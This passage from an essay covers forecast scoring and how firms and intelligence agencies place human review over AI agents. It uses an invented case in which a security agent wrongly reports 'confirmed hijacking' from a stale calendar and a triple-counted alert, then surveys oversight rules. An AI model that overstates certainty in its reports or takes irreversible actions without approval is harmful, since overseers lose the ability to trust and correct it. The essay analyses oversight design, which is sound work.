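They also want analysts to update continuously, like traders repricing their holdings. The agency then has to choose which estimate to score. An analyst who puts the chance of an invasion at 20% on Monday and 90% on Thursday, an hour before the tanks appear, will look excellent if the agency scores the last estimate, but the minister had to decide on Monday. The agency should score the estimate that was current when someone used it, which is easy if the record also stores the time of each decision.

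### When acting changes the outcome

Suppose an analyst records an 80% chance of a coup. A minister quietly warns the president, who posts the suspected plotter abroad, and no coup happens. The forecast gets a very poor Brier score of 0.64, even though it may have been the most useful one the analyst ever made.

In 2018, General Martin Herem, the new commander of Estonia's defence forces, reportedly told his intelligence chief that "failure is written into your job description". If the chief warns of war and the army mobilises, the enemy may back down, and people will complain about a false alarm. If the chief gives no warning and war comes, that is a failure too.

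A false alarm can make the next warning less credible. In May 1973 Israel's commanders thought an Egyptian attack was more likely than they did in October, according to a personal communication that Betts cites. No attack came in May, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility with the intelligence officers who had disagreed with him. When he was right in October, he could no longer persuade his colleagues. Israel's precautions in the spring may have helped deter Egypt, so the absence of an attack didn't prove Elazar wrong, but people treated it as if it did.

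Preventing forecast events can distort a forecaster's whole track record. If a forecaster issues 100 perfectly calibrated warnings at 80%, 80 of the events would happen without intervention. If the government acts on 60 of the warnings and prevents half of the 48 events that would have followed, 24 still happen. Another 32 happen in the 40 cases where it doesn't act. The total is 56, so the forecaster looks overconfident by 24 percentage points. Scoring only the 40 cases without action gives the correct 80% here, but it wouldn't if the government tended to act on the better-founded warnings.

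Acting on a bad forecast can also make it look accurate. If the minister publicly accuses a colonel who had no firm plans for a coup, the colonel may seize power to avoid arrest, and the system that predicted a coup will get credit for a correct forecast.

An analyst can reduce the problem by writing two forecasts, such as 80% if nobody intervenes and 30% if the president learns of the plot. The agency then scores only the forecast whose condition came true. The unscored forecast is often the one that led the minister to act.

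An AI agent creates this problem every time it acts on its own judgment. After a bank's fraud agent freezes a card, the strange purchases stop whether the customer was a fraud victim or on holiday, so counting later purchases doesn't measure the agent's accuracy. But the bank can ring the customer and ask who made the purchase that triggered the freeze, because the freeze can't change what happened before it. Similarly, the ministry may never learn whether the colonel would have gone through with a coup, but it can still find out whether he had cancelled leave on Monday, and why.

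## Four ways to place human review, compared on one case

A company that lets an AI agent act can place human review in four main ways. A person can approve every step, approve once just before the agent acts, or watch the agent and stop it if something looks wrong. The fourth way is to require more review for harmful or permanent actions, and to have someone check the facts separately from giving permission. Applying all four to the same incident makes the differences easier to see.

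### An accountant in Lisbon

In an invented case, Clara is an accountant at a Dublin firm. At 11 p.m. on a Tuesday, someone signs in to her account from Lisbon and starts downloading client files at 200 a minute. The firm's AI security agent reads the logs and reports, "Confirmed account hijacking." The agent can gather more data, lock the account or wipe Clara's laptop remotely.

Nobody has hijacked anything. Clara is in a Lisbon hotel, saving files to read on the flight home. The agent has made three mistakes:

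- It used a stale record. Its copy of the travel calendar dates from Friday and puts Clara in Dublin, but she booked the trip on Monday.
- It counted one alert three times. The file server raised an alert about the download, and the email system and an outside security company each passed it on, so the agent lists three detections.
- It drew an overconfident conclusion, writing "confirmed" without considering that Clara might be travelling.

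Suppose 5% of unusual sign-ins at this firm are hijackings, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the download alert is six times as likely in a hijacking as in ordinary work, and that a sign-in from a city where the calendar doesn't place the employee is four times as likely. Counting the alert once and leaving out the calendar gives odds of 6 to 19, or 24%. Including the stale calendar raises the odds to 24 to 19, or 56%. Then counting the alert three times instead of once raises them to 864 to 19, or about 98%. An up-to-date calendar would have lowered the chance to below 24%.

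The same log entries could come from a thief with Clara's password. A thief could take all 12,000 of the firm's client files in an hour. The reviewer doesn't know whether the user is Clara or a thief, so the arrangement has to work in both cases.

Security work of this kind rarely pauses by itself, so the firm has to create any pause it wants. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes US Cyber Command and the NSA as increasingly working in settings where collection, analysis, decisions and cyber effects happen continuously. The table assumes that each approval takes four minutes when there are twelve and 15 minutes when there is only one, and that the agent can lock the account by itself in one minute.

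| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees, and when | Errors most likely to get through | Files lost to a real thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at every step | Twelve small requests, one before each step | The alert counted three times | 9,600 |
| One approval before action | A short conclusion and a proposed action, just before the lock | All three | 3,000 |
| Supervision with power to stop | A list of actions, after each one starts | All three, until Clara complains | 200 |
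| Graded review | Dated evidence just after the lock, and a separate request before any wipe | Errors that the agent and the checker share | 200 |

### Approval at every step

The agent asks the on-call engineer for approval before each step, including reading the sign-in log, opening the calendar, and locking the account. Of the four arrangements, only this one has a person review the step where the stale calendar enters the case. An engineer who opens the calendar herself may notice Friday's date before any later step depends on it. This arrangement suits an agent's first weeks, when nobody knows which steps it gets wrong.

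But the request will be something like "Read the travel calendar?" The engineer approves because reading a calendar is harmless, but she hasn't judged whether the calendar is up to date. The three copies of the alert then arrive in separate requests, minutes apart, and each looks genuine. The mistake is counting the copies as separate evidence, and she can't see that from any single request. By the twelfth request she may be approving out of habit, in which case she will let "confirmed" through too.

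If the thief is real, the firm has lost four fifths of its files during 48 minutes of careful approvals. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*, an article for security managers, calls a human reviewer of such a fast agent "a systemic vulnerability rather than a control". It argues that people can't audit reasoning at machine speed, so they rubber-stamp it and add delay. That is a good argument against reviewing every step, but it doesn't justify removing review altogether. An agent that reads thousands of log entries a second may propose wiping a laptop only once a month, which leaves a person enough time to consider each proposal.

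### One approval just before action

Here the agent investigates alone and asks the engineer once, when it is ready to act. She can give her full attention to the step that could cause harm. GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* reports that the CIA's AI chief, Raman, considers human judgment at the end "critically important", especially when AI is about to take an action such as blocking a connection. Locking Clara's account is a very similar action.

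Raman's reason is that an AI model can answer the same question differently each time. This is true, but an approver who sees only one answer can't tell whether the model would answer differently if asked again.

At 11:15 the engineer reads: "Confirmed hijacking. Three detections. User is in Dublin. Lock account and wipe laptop?" The message contains all three errors, but she can't see any of them. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a proposal in The Cipher Brief for a searchable record of judgments, describes the same problem in finished intelligence reports, where the rival explanations and the doubts about sources "do not travel with the document". The engineer's review is validation without vetting, because she can judge only whether locking the account and wiping the laptop are sensible responses to a hijacking.

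The message also combines two very different actions, the lock and the wipe, in one question. She has good reason to approve the lock quickly, since 3,000 files may already have been taken, but in her hurry she approves the wipe too. The firm could fix this by making the agent ask about each action separately. It could also show the evidence on the screen, which would help under any of the four arrangements, though a real thief would keep downloading files while she read it.

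### Supervision with the power to stop

With a human on the loop, the agent locks the account at 11:01, so a thief gets only 200 files. One engineer can supervise many cases. Few arrangements work better when actions are frequent and easy to undo, and the people affected by a mistake often report it. If the lock was a mistake, Clara will ring the help desk within minutes because she can't work.

The wipe, however, may be too fast for the engineer to stop, because stopping an action requires noticing and understanding it before it finishes. Suppose the agent starts the wipe at 11:02 and it takes one minute. If the engineer needs three minutes to notice the entry and understand it, the laptop will already be empty.

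A half-hour countdown before any wipe would help, but the wipe would still go ahead if the engineer was asleep or dealing with another alarm. A permanent action should go ahead only if someone approves it. The firm would then require approval for wipes and supervise the agent's other actions, which is a simple form of graded review.

A supervisor who watches a list of actions also won't see what the agent failed to do. If the agent mistakes a thief for Clara, it takes no action and adds nothing to the list. Nobody rings the help desk either, because Clara is asleep.

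### Review graded by consequence

The firm can write down in advance what each action needs.

| Action | Harm if mistaken | Check on the facts | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sign-in logs | Very little | None beforehand | Standing rule |
| Lock an account | Some lost work | A person checks straight afterwards | Standing rule, for up to five accounts an hour |
| Read an employee's messages | Loss of privacy, which nobody can undo | A person confirms that simpler checks haven't settled the question | Privacy officer |
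| Wipe a laptop | Lost work and evidence | A person confirms the hijacking from a source outside the agent | Security manager |

At 11:01 the agent locks the account. The engineer then gets a factual question, "Is this Clara?" With it she sees the calendar, marked "copied Friday", and the alert, listed once with its two forwarded copies. She calls Clara on the number in the payroll file, because a thief could answer the work chat or could have changed the number in Clara's online profile. Clara answers, and her account is open again by 11:12.

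If Clara had been at home in Dublin, the lock would already have stopped the thief. The security manager would then decide whether to wipe the laptop, and might well choose not to. If the thief has only the password, wiping the laptop achieves nothing, and if the thief got into the laptop, wiping it destroys evidence that investigators will want. Cutting the laptop off from the network lets the manager either wipe it later or keep it as evidence.

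The two actions need different treatment because of what each mistake costs. Suppose a needless lock costs €50, and a 15-minute delay in locking out a real thief costs €30,000, or €10 for each of 3,000 files. By the formula for action thresholds, locking is worthwhile if the chance of a hijacking is above 50 / 30,050, or about 0.2%. The correct probability, 24%, is far above that, so the agent was right to lock the account despite its three mistakes.

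For the wipe, suppose a needless one costs €5,000 in lost work, while waiting until morning when there is a real thief costs only €200, because the account is already locked. The threshold for wiping is then 5,000 / 5,200, or about 96%. The agent's estimate was 98% when the correct figure was 24%, so the same mistakes would have led the agent to destroy Clara's work.

This case is fairly easy because the urgent action is reversible and the permanent one can wait. The strike team in Kabul believed its action was both urgent and permanent. Grading can't remove that difficulty, but an organisation can use it to see where to spend money on faster checks.

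Graded review also depends on how well someone sets the grades. Locking an accountant out at 11 p.m. does little harm, but the same lock could be dangerous for a hospital doctor on night duty. The harm from small actions can also add up. By the arithmetic above, the agent should lock every account with an unusual sign-in, since 5% of those are hijackings. An outsider who learned this could shut down the firm on the last day of the tax year by triggering 300 alerts. The standing rule therefore covers at most five accounts an hour.

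The check on the facts can also fail. If the engineer opens the same calendar instead of ringing Clara, she repeats the first mistake. A small firm may also have only one person awake. That person can answer both questions, preferably on separate screens, but after just saying that the account is hijacked, they will probably find it hard to refuse the wipe.

### When gathering data needs its own review

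Reading can cause harm that can't be undone, although permission systems often treat reading as safe and changing things as risky. If the agent searches Clara's mailbox for signs of a thief, it may find her letter to a recruiter. The firm would then know that she is looking for another job, even after it unlocked her account.

It also gives the agent a new theory, that Clara is stealing the files to take with her. A wide enough search will usually find something odd about an innocent person. Suppose the agent runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of looking suspicious when nothing is wrong. The chance that at least one looks suspicious is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If one does and the agent reports it without the 19 clean results, collecting more data will have made its assessment worse.

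Collection also takes time. If the agent spends 20 minutes reading messages before it locks the account, a real thief takes another 4,000 files. Continuing to collect therefore means deciding to wait before acting, and a log that records only "gathered more data" omits the decision to wait.

A reviewer can ask which answers would change what the firm does. It would matter a lot whether the sign-in came from Clara's own laptop, and the agent can find out in seconds from logs it already has. Her letter to a recruiter would not show who is using the account. Some checks, such as asking the user to prove their identity, could alert a thief and prompt them to download faster, so the agent should lock the account first.

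### Who answers for the conclusion

In Martin's terms, the firm delegates its "senses" when the agent reads the logs, and its "sense-making" when the agent decides what they mean. Locking the account is a third power, outside Martin's definition. The firm can therefore give the agent the first two and keep some or all of the third.

The firm is also better placed than most users of intelligence, because the engineer can call Clara. When a firsthand check is easy, relying on the agent's account alone is much harder to excuse.

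*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. These can go to different parties. The firm can give an agent authority to lock accounts, but a person has to remain accountable, because the agent can't explain itself to Clara's clients or lose its job. The paper also criticises existing methods of delegation for relying on simple rules that don't adapt when conditions change. That criticism applies to the firm's table of actions, which someone wrote for ordinary conditions.

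McMahon (2024), an American intelligence analyst, makes the fullest argument about ownership in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. He wants the human analyst to stay responsible for any assessment that AI helped to produce, and proposes adding this responsibility to the objectivity standard in ICD 203. Analysts would have to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

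He also set out what a tool must do before an analyst can meet two of the nine tradecraft standards, separating information from judgment and analysing alternatives. It must cite the original documents, mark which words come directly from them, and keep facts apart from descriptions. In his example, a surveillance report on a suspected spy, the tool should state that the driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, and only then suggest, with a source, that this may be an attempt to shake off surveillance. Writing that the suspect "drove evasively" would hide the judgment inside the description. For Clara, the equivalent is writing "downloaded 2,200 files in 11 minutes" instead of "stole files".

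McMahon's tool must also revise its findings if a later report shows that the driver was someone else, and must say why the rival explanation was less convincing. An agent that met those conditions would have had to say why it rejected "Clara is travelling", and might have noticed the date on the calendar.

His rule has two gaps when applied to agents. First, he deliberately limits it to the analyst's judgments and leaves out the mass of data that AI may have processed beforehand, because analysts often can't know where AI has sorted or searched their material. But the stale calendar and the repeated alert come from the part he leaves out. Second, he assumes the analyst has time to form an independent view. An engineer who has 90 seconds and one line of text can be made to sign for the conclusion, but she doesn't own it in any useful sense. Unless the firm gives her the evidence, the time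 and the power to say no, its ownership rule will mainly determine who is blamed.

McMahon suggests testing for such problems in advance. One committee would imagine how an agency will use a tool, and another would work out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure. A firm could do a small version of this in an afternoon by asking how its agent might wipe the wrong laptop.

### The argument for speed

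Officials who want faster AI adoption argue that waiting is also dangerous. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes Ratcliffe as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist". Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the agencies could become obsolete unless they radically change their processes to meet customers' demands.

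The May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes a similar complaint about ICD 203. Relevance to the decision-maker is the fifth of nine standards and appears on page six of eight, so analysts could conclude that it isn't a main concern. The article argues that relevance and timeliness should come first, and acknowledges that this will create tension with rigour and completeness.

The same article would keep the checks and extend the standards to cover more, including the data an AI system used, the prompts, and why someone chose that model. It also predicts that AI will make testing rival explanations quick enough to do routinely. Its argument is about which standard should give way when there isn't time to meet them all. A good standard should allow "lock now, decide about the laptop tomorrow" at 11:01, because for Clara's account that is more useful than a complete report at midnight.

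Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues for caution in *Judgment Under Tempo*. He says that systems that reward speed and easily readable results gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. This rarely shows up as an immediate error. Suppose the firm scores its engineers on how quickly they close cases. They can close a case by reporting "confirmed hijacking" but not "can't tell yet", so they learn to prefer the first. Most weeks nothing goes wrong, and the firm sees only that its cases close faster.

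The two sides disagree less about Clara than it seems from their language. The firm needs to apply the lock quickly and be careful about using the word "confirmed", and it can do both if it doesn't wait for a conclusion before applying the lock.

### What the rules cover

The main rules differ in whether they govern the assessment, the action or both.

| Rule | Applies to | Assessment | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
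| ICD 203 and ICD 206 | US intelligence analysis | Yes | No |
| ICD 505 | AI in US intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes, for decisions that rely on AI |
| Directive 3000.09 | US weapons with autonomous functions | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems, outside defence and national security | Yes | Yes |

ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes ICD 203 and ICD 206, which cover only the written assessment. ICD 505 goes further by making staff responsible for decisions as well as analysis. With this separate directive, ODNI adopted something close to McMahon's ownership rule in January 2025, seven months after his report. *ICD 505* also sets up a council of the agencies' chief AI officers to oversee governance and risk. None of the three directives specifies at what point a person must approve an agent's action.

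A US statute also imposes duties relevant to the evidence behind an assessment. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, intelligence agencies need policies on testing AI, documenting audits and tracking linked systems when a model changes. Tracking linked systems matters for an AI agent because a new model can change the behaviour of everything that relies on it.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) adds that anyone who authorises or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive excludes cyber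 capabilities, so it wouldn't cover an agent like the Dublin firm's even on a Pentagon network.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, so a newer version may since have replaced the 2023 text. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that the update might relax the required human judgment for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that Congress was working on its own rules, though the panel's approval does not make them law.

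CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes the most useful proposal for closing the gap between assessment and action: the whole chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The rules on weapons would then apply to the software that labelled the target as well as to the missile. At Minab, the missile went where people sent it, so this change would have put the legal duty much closer to the mistake.

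NSPM-11 covers more than weapons. According to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*, the memorandum orders agencies to remove barriers to using AI, while leaving commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping within the law. It also required new governance guidance for national security AI within 90 days. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Whether that criticism is fair depends largely on the guidance, because an agency head can be responsible for thousands of automated actions even if no rule requires a person to review any of them.

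Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific about reviewers. Makers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The Act thus covers both the assessment and the action. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.

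One part of Article 14 comes close to separating the check on the facts from the decision to act. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, two competent people must each confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Someone still has to decide what to do after the identity is confirmed.

The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027 for many of them, including those used in employment, so a firm needs to check which date applies to its system. The Dublin firm's agent probably isn't high-risk as long as it only looks for intruders. If the firm also used it to judge how employees behave, for example by searching Clara's mailbox for signs of disloyalty, the agent could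 fall under the Act's rules for monitoring workers.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A European intelligence service could therefore use AI to warn of a coup without meeting Article 14, though national law may impose its own limits. The same software would have to comply if a company sold it to a police force for a high-risk use.
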